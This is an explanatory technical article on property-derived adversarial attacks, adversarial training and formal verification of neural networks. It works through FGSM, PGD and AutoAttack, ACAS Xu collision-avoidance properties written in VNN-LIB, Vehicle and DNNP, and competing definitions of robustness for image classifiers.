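# Adversarial attacks derived from formal robustness properties, for training and evaluating neural networks

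## How a robustness property defines an attack

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a search for an input on which the trained network gives a wrong output, usually an input very close to one it handles correctly. Researchers use these attacks to test networks, and also train networks on the inputs they find. A formal robustness property is a logical statement that specifies which inputs a network may receive and what conditions its outputs must then satisfy. Because this defines exactly what counts as a failure, a program can use the property to compute where an attack should search and what it should search for.

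Most of this work concerns neural network classifiers. Such a classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct labels.

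Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also mislead another network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this weakness to the models' largely linear behaviour. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by at most ε can shift the output by ε·m·n. Because an image has thousands of pixels, tiny changes to each can add up to a large shift. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that most convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have this weakness.

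"Very close" is usually measured with a norm. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists four. The L0 norm counts how many input values changed, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. All points within distance ε of a given input form its ε-ball. Under L∞ the ball is a cube, in which each pixel may move up or down by up to ε independently of the others. A single ε suits pixels better than a controller whose inputs are speeds and angles, so *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) uses the more general hyper-rectangle, which has separate lower and upper bounds for each input value.

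### The property and its negation

Robustness properties in this field have a common form:

for every input x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem that current verification tools solve as showing that whenever a network's input satisfies a precondition P, its output satisfies a postcondition Q. For an image classifier, P might be "x lies within ε of this photograph" and Q "the correct class has the highest score", although papers differ over the right Q.

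A statement about every input is false as soon as one input breaks it. The negation of the property is therefore:

some input x meets P(x) and breaks Q(f(x)).

Such an input is a counterexample, and for a robustness property it is an adversarial example. The negation also fully describes the attacker's task, because P defines the search region and the objective is to violate Q. An attack is property-derived when it takes its search region and objective from the property in this way.

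A gradient-based attack needs a numerical objective instead of a yes-or-no condition. For classification, the natural choice is the margin, which is the score of the required class minus the highest competing score. The postcondition Q holds when the margin is zero or more, so the attacker tries to make the margin negative. Postconditions that combine several comparisons with "and" and "or" need a differentiable logic, which is a rule for turning a formula into a numerical loss.

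A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works. It has two inputs and two classes, A and B, with scores

y_A = ReLU(x1 + x2) and y_B = ReLU(2·x1 − x2).

At the point (0.5, 0.5) the scores are 1.0 and 0.5, so the prediction is A. The property's precondition is that x1 and x2 each lie within ε of 0.5, and its postcondition is that y_A is at least y_B. While both ReLUs receive positive numbers, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (2·x1 − x2) = 2·x2 − x1, which is 0.5 at the centre. The margin shrinks as x1 rises and x2 falls, so its minimum over the square is 0.5 − 3ε, at the corner (0.5 + ε, 0.5 − ε). With ε = 0.1 the minimum is 0.2, and the property holds. With ε = 0.2 the margin at the corner (0.7, 0.3) is −0.1, and the property fails. The largest ε for which the property holds is 1/6.

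The same example illustrates a formalisation that connects attacks to formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving systems correct. A verification problem consists of a system, its environment and a specification. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) treats the network as the system, the attacker as the environment and robustness as the specification. The attacker must find an input that is admissible (a valid image, for instance), lies within a set distance of the original, and changes the network's behaviour in the intended way. An attacker can optimise either the size of the change or the damage it does. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label; in the two-input network, errors become possible once the change exceeds 1/6. Most later attacks fix the distance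 and look for the most damaging change within it, which in the example gives a margin of −0.1 for ε = 0.2.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The gradient of a function gives its rate of change with respect to each input. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to raise it.

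The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here L is the loss, θ the weights and y the correct label. Each input value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the result is exactly the worst point in the cube. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images that FGSM had altered with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

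In the two-input network, the usual loss, cross-entropy, equals log(1 + e^−margin), so it rises as the margin falls. The loss gradient at the centre is positive for x1 and negative for x2. One FGSM step with ε = 0.2 therefore reaches the counterexample (0.7, 0.3), where the scores are 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B.

A single step works here because the margin is linear along the way. In a deep network the gradient at the starting point describes only its immediate surroundings, and a long step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

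1. Start at the original input or at a random point of the allowed region.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every input by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
3. If the new point lies outside the allowed region, project it back to the nearest allowed point. For a cube or a hyper-rectangle this means clipping each input to its bounds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of iterations, then restart from new random points and keep the most damaging input.

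One iteration is x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y))), where Π is the projection. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.15, the first step from the centre of the example reaches (0.65, 0.35), where the margin is still 0.05. The second step would reach (0.8, 0.2), but clipping moves it to (0.7, 0.3). A run that starts at (0.31, 0.69) first lowers both inputs, because the second ReLU outputs zero there and the margin is x1 + x2. This step makes the second ReLU active, and three more steps lead to the same corner.

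Larger networks have many such bends, and a run may stop at a point that is only locally the worst. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

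A more common problem is a badly configured attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying both scores in the two-input network by 1,000 shows the problem with the loss. The predictions and counterexamples stay the same, but the margin at the centre becomes 500, the computed confidence in class A rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic. PGD started at the centre therefore does not move, and it reports no counterexample at ε = 0.2 although one exists. Croce and Hein found the same effect in a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero until they divided the scores by a constant, after which the same attack measured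 robustness much more accurately.

AutoPGD adjusts its step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the highest loss has changed since then, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. It was proposed with an alternative to cross-entropy, a loss that divides the margin by another difference between scores so that rescaling the scores does not change the loss.

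AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: AutoPGD with cross-entropy; AutoPGD with the rescaling-proof loss, aimed at particular wrong classes; FAB, which looks for small changes; and Square Attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robustness than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack because it is still a popular benchmark.

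### Training on the attack's results

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all allowed changes δ.

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of examples using the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked examples.

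Adversarial training makes networks more accurate under attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs, the error rate on FGSM images from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD inputs and, under the strongest attacks they tried, measured accuracy above 89% on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10.

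If the true inner maximum is small for an input, no allowed change to that input can do harm. But PGD returns only the highest loss it has found, which may be below the maximum, so a low training loss under attack is evidence of robustness but does not guarantee it. Adversarial training also has one particular postcondition built in. *Property-Driven Training*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language in which engineers write network properties, calls this the method's main limitation. Property-driven training removes this limitation by adding a loss for violating whatever property the engineer has written, usually at inputs that an attack has found.

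### What an attack and a proof can establish

Every attack in this section is a falsifier, a program that searches for counterexamples to a property. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds. For example, *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) tested a gradient-free sampling falsifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. On one network that violates a safety rule, 96 of 100 runs found a violation and the other four found none.

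A verifier tries to prove the property for all allowed inputs, or to return a counterexample. In the terms that Meng and colleagues use, a verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A verifier that is both always reaches the right answer, given enough time. (The 2021 falsifier paper also calls its program "sound but incomplete", but there "sound" means that every reported counterexample is genuine.)

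A complete verifier for a ReLU network can split the problem by which ReLUs are on and which are off, because the network is linear within each such pattern. In the example with ε = 0.2, x1 + x2 is at least 0.6, so the first ReLU is always on and two patterns remain. When the second ReLU is off, the margin is x1 + x2, so it is at least 0.6. When the second ReLU is on, the margin is 2·x2 − x1, which reaches its minimum of −0.1 at the counterexample (0.7, 0.3). With ε = 0.1, both ReLUs are on throughout the square and the minimum margin is 0.2, which proves that the robustness property holds.

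Two ReLUs allow at most four activation patterns, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, explains that checking bounds on the outputs of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A short counterexample is enough to show that a bound fails, but a proof that it holds must cover every input. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle all such cases in time polynomial in the size of the network.

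Many verifiers therefore give up completeness for speed and compute bounds that are safe but loose. The crudest method tracks an interval for each score separately. In the example, y_A is at least 1 − 2ε and y_B is at most 0.5 + 3ε, which gives a guaranteed margin of 0.5 − 5ε. The true worst-case margin is 0.5 − 3ε. The interval bound is lower because it combines the smallest y_A with the largest y_B, and no single input produces both.

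| ε | True worst margin | Interval bound | FGSM or PGD from the centre | Interval verifier | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | finds nothing | proves the property | proves the property |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.25 | finds nothing | undecided | proves the property |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.50 | finds (0.7, 0.3) | undecided | finds a counterexample |

Even a proof of robustness is about a mathematical model of the network, which can differ from the network as a computer runs it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the computer's rounding operations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Verifiers still provide by far the strongest evidence available. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*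 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest yearly contest comparing verifiers' speed and the size of network they can handle.

### Three ways to measure compliance

A property about one image is either true or false, so to grade a whole network, researchers test the property around many images and report a percentage. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) defined three of these measures, which differ in how they choose the inputs to check.

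Constraint accuracy is the share of test points at which a random allowed input satisfies the property. It estimates how rarely an ordinary user would encounter a violation. Constraint security is the share of test points at which the input found by an attack, usually PGD, still satisfies the property. Verified satisfaction, which Casadio and colleagues call constraint satisfaction, is the share of test points at which a verifier proves the property for every allowed input.

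Testing on random inputs can overstate a network's robustness. In the two-input example with ε = 0.2, the counterexamples fill a triangle in one corner, 1/64 of the square, so a random input satisfies the property 98.4% of the time. PGD finds that corner in two steps. The gap between random testing and attack can become extreme for networks with more inputs. In 2025 experiments on MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues tested whether an ordinarily trained network's outputs stayed nearly constant when each pixel changed by up to 0.3. The property held 85.64% of the time under random changes (constraint accuracy) and 0.49% of the time under attack (constraint security).

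Constraint security is an optimistic estimate of verified satisfaction, since it can never be lower on the same test points. If a property holds for every allowed input around a test point, it holds for the one the attack returns, so every verified point also counts as secure. A point also counts as secure if a counterexample exists but the attack misses it. Constraint accuracy can be higher or lower than constraint security. In the version of the example with scores multiplied by 1,000, PGD from the centre finds no counterexample, while random sampling would eventually hit the triangle.

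Verified satisfaction can instead be too low, because a point where the verifier runs out of time counts as unproved even if the property holds there. It is also hard to interpret without its ε. In Vehicle's tutorial, a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, passed verification on 413 of 500 images at the smallest ε, and on 149, 19 and 0 at three successively larger values.

The amount by which constraint security overstates robustness depends on the network and the attack. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, trained MNIST networks with several differentiable logics, then measured constraint security and the share of images on which a verifier could prove the property, both at ε = 0.2. With Gödel logic, AutoPGD found no counterexample on 94.7% of test images, but the verifier proved the property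 on none of the images it checked. It left only 0.4% of its cases undecided, so time limits do not explain the gap, and almost every image it checked had a counterexample. The verifier checked only a random subset of the test images, but sampling cannot account for a gap this large.

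## Aircraft collision avoidance: writing the rules in specification languages and searching for violations

ACAS Xu (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, for unmanned aircraft) advises an aircraft whether and how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Engineers first stored its advice in lookup tables of about 2 GB. According to MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, 45 small networks can replace those tables in about 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the vertical separation (nine values), hence names such as 1_6 and 3_2.

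Each network receives five numbers: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six layers of 50 ReLU units turn these into five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict (COC, no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Frama-C's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* attributes the networks' popularity as a benchmark to their few inputs and clear meaning.

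Unlike the image classifiers described earlier, these networks output the advisory with the lowest score. A high score for COC therefore marks COC as a bad option.

The benchmark has ten properties. Property 1 caps the COC score. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each require a specific advisory in a given situation, and properties 3, 4, 7 and 8 rule out some advisories. For example, property 3 forbids COC when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Ladner and colleagues check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 test cases.

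### Property 2 and its counterexamples

Property 2 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft itself. Its precondition has three bounds:

- the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 km);
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second;
- the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.

The two angles can take any value. The postcondition is that COC does not have the highest score. This is a weak requirement, because a network can satisfy it and still advise a turn, as long as COC is not its last choice.

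The precondition describes a hyper-rectangle that has no data point at its centre. In the benchmark, distances go up to 60,760 feet, the aircraft's own speed ranges from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's speed ranges from 0 to 1,200. Property 2's region fills about one five-thousandth of that space, and an attacker may search the whole region.

The attacker negates the postcondition and searches this region for an input where the COC score is at least as high as each of the other four. A suitable objective to maximize is the COC score minus the highest other score, and any input in the region where this difference is zero or more is a counterexample.

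The lowest-score convention is easy to get wrong. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes property 2 as forbidding COC as the optimal action, and calls an output unsafe when the COC score is the minimum. An attack based on this description would search for inputs where a slow aircraft is 17 km away and the network correctly outputs COC, meaning there is no conflict.

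### The same rule in three languages

Reluplex, the verifier that introduced this benchmark in 2017, had a custom version for each property. Anyone who wanted to run another verifier had to translate the properties again. Specification languages avoid this by keeping each property separate from the program that checks it.

**VNN-LIB** is the format that most verifiers read. A VNN-LIB file constrains a network's inputs and outputs, while the network itself sits in a separate file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained models. In version 1.0, variables beginning with X stand for inputs and those beginning with Y for outputs. After declaring its ten variables, a file for property 2 continues:

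```
; distance
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.679857769))
; angle to the intruder, intruder's heading
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (>= X_2 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
; own speed
(assert (>= X_3 0.45))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
; intruder's speed
(assert (>= X_4 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_4 -0.45))
; COC has the highest score
(assert (<= Y_1 Y_0))
(assert (<= Y_2 Y_0))
(assert (<= Y_3 Y_0))
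(assert (<= Y_4 Y_0))
```

The bounds look unfamiliar because the networks take rescaled inputs. An own speed of 1,145 becomes (1145 − 650)/1100 = 0.45, and an intruder speed of 60 becomes (60 − 600)/1200 = −0.45.

The last four lines state the violation, not the rule. VNN-LIB files describe counterexamples, so "satisfiable" means that the solver has found an input that breaks the property, and "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. A falsifier can therefore use any such file as an attack goal without negating anything. Here, it can take its search region from the first ten lines and its objective from the last four. Whoever writes the file must negate the rule by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. If they forget, the solver will look for inputs that obey the rule.

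VNN-LIB can combine comparisons with "and" and "or". For example, a counterexample to property 7, which forbids both strong turns, is an input on which strong left or strong right has the lowest score. But the format has no way to name and reuse a definition, so files grow with the network. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property for images that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

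**Vehicle** is a language for people to write in. Its user states the rule itself, in the original units, and can build it from named parts:

```
type Input  = Tensor Rat [5]
type Output = Tensor Rat [5]

@network
acasXu : Input -> Output

distantAndSlow : Input -> Bool
distantAndSlow x =
  x ! distance      >= 55947.691 and
  x ! ownSpeed      >= 1145 and
  x ! intruderSpeed <= 60

highestScore : Input -> Bool
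highestScore x = forall j .
  acasXu (normalise x) ! coc >= acasXu (normalise x) ! j

@property
property2 : Bool
property2 = forall x .
  validInput x and distantAndSlow x => not (highestScore x)
```

Here `x ! distance` selects one entry of the input. Definitions elsewhere in the file assign indices to the inputs and outputs (`distance`, `coc` and so on), give the permitted range of each measurement (`validInput`) and rescale the measurements for the network (`normalise`). The types in the first lines let Vehicle reject a file that refers to a sixth input or passes the network a vector of the wrong length. The user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler.

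According to *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023), Vehicle can use one specification to write VNN-LIB queries for a verifier such as Marabou, generate a loss function for training a network to satisfy the property, and export the property to Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. The export allows a proof about the network to become part of a proof about the whole aircraft. In 2023 Vehicle had no separate function for finding counterexamples, although training with its loss functions involved a search for them.

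**DNNP** is a property language embedded in Python. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, designed it for their framework of that name, which passes a single property to many verifiers. Property 2 takes a few lines:

```
from dnnv.properties import *
import numpy as np

N = Network("N")
lower = np.array([[0.6, -0.5, -0.5, 0.45, -0.5]])
upper = np.array([[0.679857769, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, -0.45]])

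Forall(
    x,
    Implies(
        lower <= x <= upper,
        np.argmax(N(x)) != 0,
    ),
)
```

`argmax` returns the position of the highest score, and COC is at position 0. In DNNP, as in Vehicle, the user writes the rule and the software negates it. DNNP can import any Python package, so a property can load a dataset with the same code that prepared it for training. DNNP has a quantifier, `Forall`, although Cordeiro and colleagues criticise it for lacking quantifiers. Their criticism that it lacks strong typing is fair.

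DNNV translates a DNNP file into the input formats of 13 verifiers. If a verifier accepts only certain kinds of property, DNNV first rewrites the property into one of those kinds. When the verifier returns a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to confirm the violation. Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks and found 223 pairings of verifier and benchmark that could in principle work. DNNV raised the number that did work from 68 to 166. Attack software can use the same files. DNNF's *Basic Usage* documents a falsifier that takes a DNNP property and an ONNX network as input.

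### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 became a standard without a full definition. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four gaps:

- **Syntax.** No document laid down exactly which files were valid, so developers of different solvers implemented incompatible variants.
- **Types.** A file could not state whether its numbers were real numbers or the finite-precision numbers that computers use.
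- **Semantics.** No rule fixed the exact mathematical question that a file posed, so nobody could prove that a solver, or a program that generates VNN-LIB, handled it correctly.
- **Expressivity.** A file could refer to only one network, with one input and one output.

The last gap excludes many sensible rules. For example, an engineer might require that moving the intruder further away, with everything else unchanged, never raises the COC score. This rule compares the network's outputs on two inputs, so no single input can violate it. To express such a rule, users of version 1.0 had to merge two copies of the network into one ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the network people deploy, and that the solver cannot reuse results from one copy when it analyses the other.

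Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025. A file now declares its networks before constraining them. After a line with the version number, the rule about distance becomes:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [1,5])
  (declare-output V real [1,5]))

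; both runs share all measurements except distance
(assert (== U[0,1] X[0,1]))
(assert (== U[0,2] X[0,2]))
(assert (== U[0,3] X[0,3]))
(assert (== U[0,4] X[0,4]))
; the intruder is at least as far away in the second run
(assert (>= U[0,0] X[0,0]))
; but the COC score is higher
(assert (> V[0,0] Y[0,0]))
```

A complete file would also bound the inputs. The line `(equal-to f)` specifies that both declarations refer to the same model, so the solver can share bounds between the two runs. A counterexample is now a pair of inputs that differ only in distance, so an attack searches over six numbers instead of ten.

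Comparing two different networks works in much the same way. An engineer who has retrained a network, or stored its weights at lower precision, may want to check whether its scores are still close to the old ones. The engineer can use `isomorphic-to` to declare that the two networks have the same structure but may have different weights. The file then specifies a search for an input on which the two networks' scores differ by more than a tolerance.

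The 2026 verification competition included two ACAS Xu benchmarks, one of each kind, called monotonic and isomorphic. Each has 50 test cases and exists only in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues list their sizes but do not yet describe their exact properties, so the rule above illustrates the type and may differ from the one used in the competition.

Version 2.0 also has a formal grammar, allows several inputs and outputs per network, and lets a file constrain values in hidden layers. ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing, so Roy and colleagues list what VNN-LIB needs from any model format, such as its number types and the function that a model computes, and define the language's semantics in those terms. A new release of ONNX then requires a new description of ONNX but no new version of VNN-LIB. They also wrote the definition in Agda, which checks it for internal consistency.

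The word `real` in the example addresses the gap in types by explicitly allowing the solver to ignore rounding. The author accepts that the answer may then be wrong for the network as deployed. To get an answer about the deployed network, the author writes `float32` or another machine type instead.

Adoption has been quick. In 2026, every benchmark in the competition's regular track had a 2.0 version, although some solvers used version 1.0 when they did not support a construct in 2.0.

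### Searching for violations without gradients

A solver or attack can use any method once it has a region and a goal. FFN, the falsifier in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, only runs the network on chosen inputs and looks at the scores. It therefore works with any activation function, including those whose gradient is unavailable or useless.

FFN first turns the postcondition into a single number to raise or lower. Property 2 requires COC to score lower than at least one other advisory, and COC appears on the same side of all four comparisons, so FFN sets out to maximise the COC score. The search then proceeds as follows:

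1. Draw 150 random points from the current region (30 for each of the five inputs) and run the network on them. If any point violates the full property, report it and stop.
2. Otherwise, label the few points with the highest COC scores as good and the rest as bad. The best point found so far always stays in the comparison.
3. Pick one of the five inputs and one good point at random. For each bad point, move the lower or upper bound of that input to a random value between the bad point and the good one. This cuts the bad point out of the region.
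4. Repeat from step 1 in the smaller region. Once every side is shorter than 0.000001, start again with new random numbers, until 60 seconds have passed.

A small example from the paper shows one round. The property is that a network's single output stays below 15 when x1 is between 4 and 6 and x2 is between 1 and 5. Three random points, (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 4), give outputs of 8, 14 and 13. None violates the property, but (6, 4) comes closest. FFN picks x1 and raises its lower bound, first to 5 and then to 6, which excludes the other two points. It then draws (6, 5), which gives an output of 16 and violates the property.

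FFN's objective is cruder than the one described earlier for property 2. It improves when an input raises all five scores together, but such an input may be no closer to a violation, which requires COC's score to overtake the other four. This cannot produce false alarms, because FFN checks the full property at every point. But it can make the search shrink its region around the wrong place, which is one reason for the restarts.

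*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* ran FFN 100 times on each network and compared its average time with those of two verifiers, NNENUM and Neurify. The table gives results for six of the networks that violate property 2.

| Network | Points FFN tried (average) | FFN (seconds) | NNENUM (seconds) | Neurify (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3_9 | 35 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.1 |
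| 4_1 | 986 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 2_9 | 2,012 | 0.5 | 50 | 6 |
| 3_2 | 18,921 | 5 | 13 | timed out |
| 1_2 | 35,872 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| 1_6 | 69,740 | 19 | 29 | 33 |

FFN was usually the fastest, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. Its detailed results cover 36 networks for property 2, and on 27 of them it needed less than a tenth of a second on average. (The paper's text gives 43 as the number of networks that violate property 2. That figure is doubtful, because 43 is also the length of its whole list of results, which includes seven entries for other properties.)

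Many of these violations were easy to find. On 19 of the 36 networks, FFN needed fewer than 150 points on average, so it typically succeeded in the first batch, before it began shrinking the region. Plain random testing would have done as well there. On network 3_9, roughly one point in 35 of the region must be a counterexample. For properties 3 and 4, the first point tested was a violation in all 100 runs on each of the three networks that violate them. The directed search is useful on networks such as 1_2 and 1_6, where violations are rare, but its lead over the verifiers shrinks or disappears on these networks.

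The comparison also favours FFN because the average times leave out runs that found nothing and the list includes only cases in which more than 90% of runs succeeded. More importantly, NNENUM proved that property 1 holds on all 45 networks, while FFN could only report that it had found no violation. The paper therefore recommends running FFN first to find the false properties quickly, then using a verifier on the rest. Running FFN on all 450 combinations of network and property took 4.5 hours.

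Five is also a small number of inputs. At the same 30 points per input, an MNIST image with 784 pixels would need 23,520 points in every round, and each round narrows the range of only one pixel. The paper leaves tests on images to future work.

Gradient-free search is still in use. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, covers the region with evenly spread points and then refines the search around the highest and lowest outputs it has found. Unlike FFN, it sometimes reports that a property holds, when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", because the network's true output range may be wider.

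## Four definitions of robustness for image classifiers

Image classifiers are usually required to give nearly the same output when a photograph changes slightly. Nobody can write a rule about the pixels of a shirt comparable to the rules engineers can write in advance for what a collision-avoidance network must not do when an intruder is directly ahead. Researchers have turned the requirement for images into several formulas that sometimes contradict one another. Casadio and colleagues collected four from existing training methods and worked out which imply which. They then trained networks to satisfy one formula and tested them against others.

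All four definitions have the precondition that the input x lies within ε of a given image x̂, but their postconditions differ. In the table, f(x) is the network's list of scores, c is the true class, f_c(x) is that class's score, and ‖·‖ is a distance.

| Definition | Postcondition | Attack objective |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | maximise ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x̂‖ | maximise ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − L·‖x − x̂‖ |
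| Classification robustness | class c has the highest score | minimise the margin |
| Strong classification robustness | f_c(x) ≥ η | minimise f_c(x) |

Standard robustness limits how much the scores may change. Lipschitz robustness makes that limit proportional to the change in the input. Classification robustness requires only that the true class has the highest score. Strong classification robustness keeps the true class's score above a threshold η. This last definition comes from DL2, an early differentiable logic, whose developers set η to 0.52.

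The two-input network from the first section shows how the definitions can disagree. At the centre (0.5, 0.5) its scores are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. With ε = 0.1 and the largest single change as the distance for both inputs and outputs, the results are:

| Definition | Worst input | What happens there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | (0.6, 0.4) | the margin is 0.2 | holds |
| Standard, δ = 0.25 | (0.6, 0.4) | y_B rises by 0.3 | fails |
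| Lipschitz, L = 2.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | y_B moves three times as far as the inputs | fails |
| Strong classification, η = 0.9 | (0.4, 0.4) | y_A falls to 0.8 | fails |

### Which definitions imply which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = L·ε, because the input moves by at most ε. In the two-input network, the scores never move more than three times as far as the inputs. The network therefore satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 3, and standard robustness with δ = 0.3 when ε = 0.1.

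Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. Consider a network with one input and the output ReLU(100·x) − ReLU(100·x − 0.1). The output climbs from 0 to 0.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.001, and is flat everywhere else. It never differs from its value at x = 0 by more than 0.1, but it violates Lipschitz robustness there for every L below 100. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a finite Lipschitz constant, even if nobody knows its value. Casadio and colleagues write that some models with standard robustness are not Lipschitz robust for any L. This can be true of functions with jumps, but not of the ReLU networks they tested.

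Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, because only one class can hold more than half of the probability. The implication can fail with raw scores. In the two-input network with ε = 0.2, y_A never falls below 0.6, so the strong property holds with η = 0.52, but at (0.7, 0.3) class B has the highest score, 1.1. Flinkow and colleagues define the property with raw scores in their 2026 experiments. Classification robustness doesn't imply the strong version either, since the most likely of ten classes can have a probability of only 0.3.

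Neither standard nor Lipschitz robustness implies either of the classification properties, and neither classification property implies standard or Lipschitz robustness. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two handwritten sevens. The first is clear, and the network gives it an 85% probability of being a 7. A small change to the image that lowers this to 83% violates neither standard nor classification robustness. If the probability falls to 45% and the network classifies the image as a 9, the change violates both. The second seven is ambiguous, and the network gives it a 51% probability of being a 7. A small change that raises this to 91% violates standard robustness but not classification robustness, since the class stays the same. If a change instead lowers it to 49% and the class becomes 9, it violates classification robustness but not standard robustness, because the output has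 hardly moved.

Casadio and colleagues argue that standard robustness is right in both of the ambiguous cases, but whether it is depends on how people use the output. A doctor who reads the probability would want to know that invisible noise can raise it by 40 points. That rise would not affect a sorting machine that acts only on the winning class, but a drop from 51% to 49% would make the machine send the letter to the wrong address.

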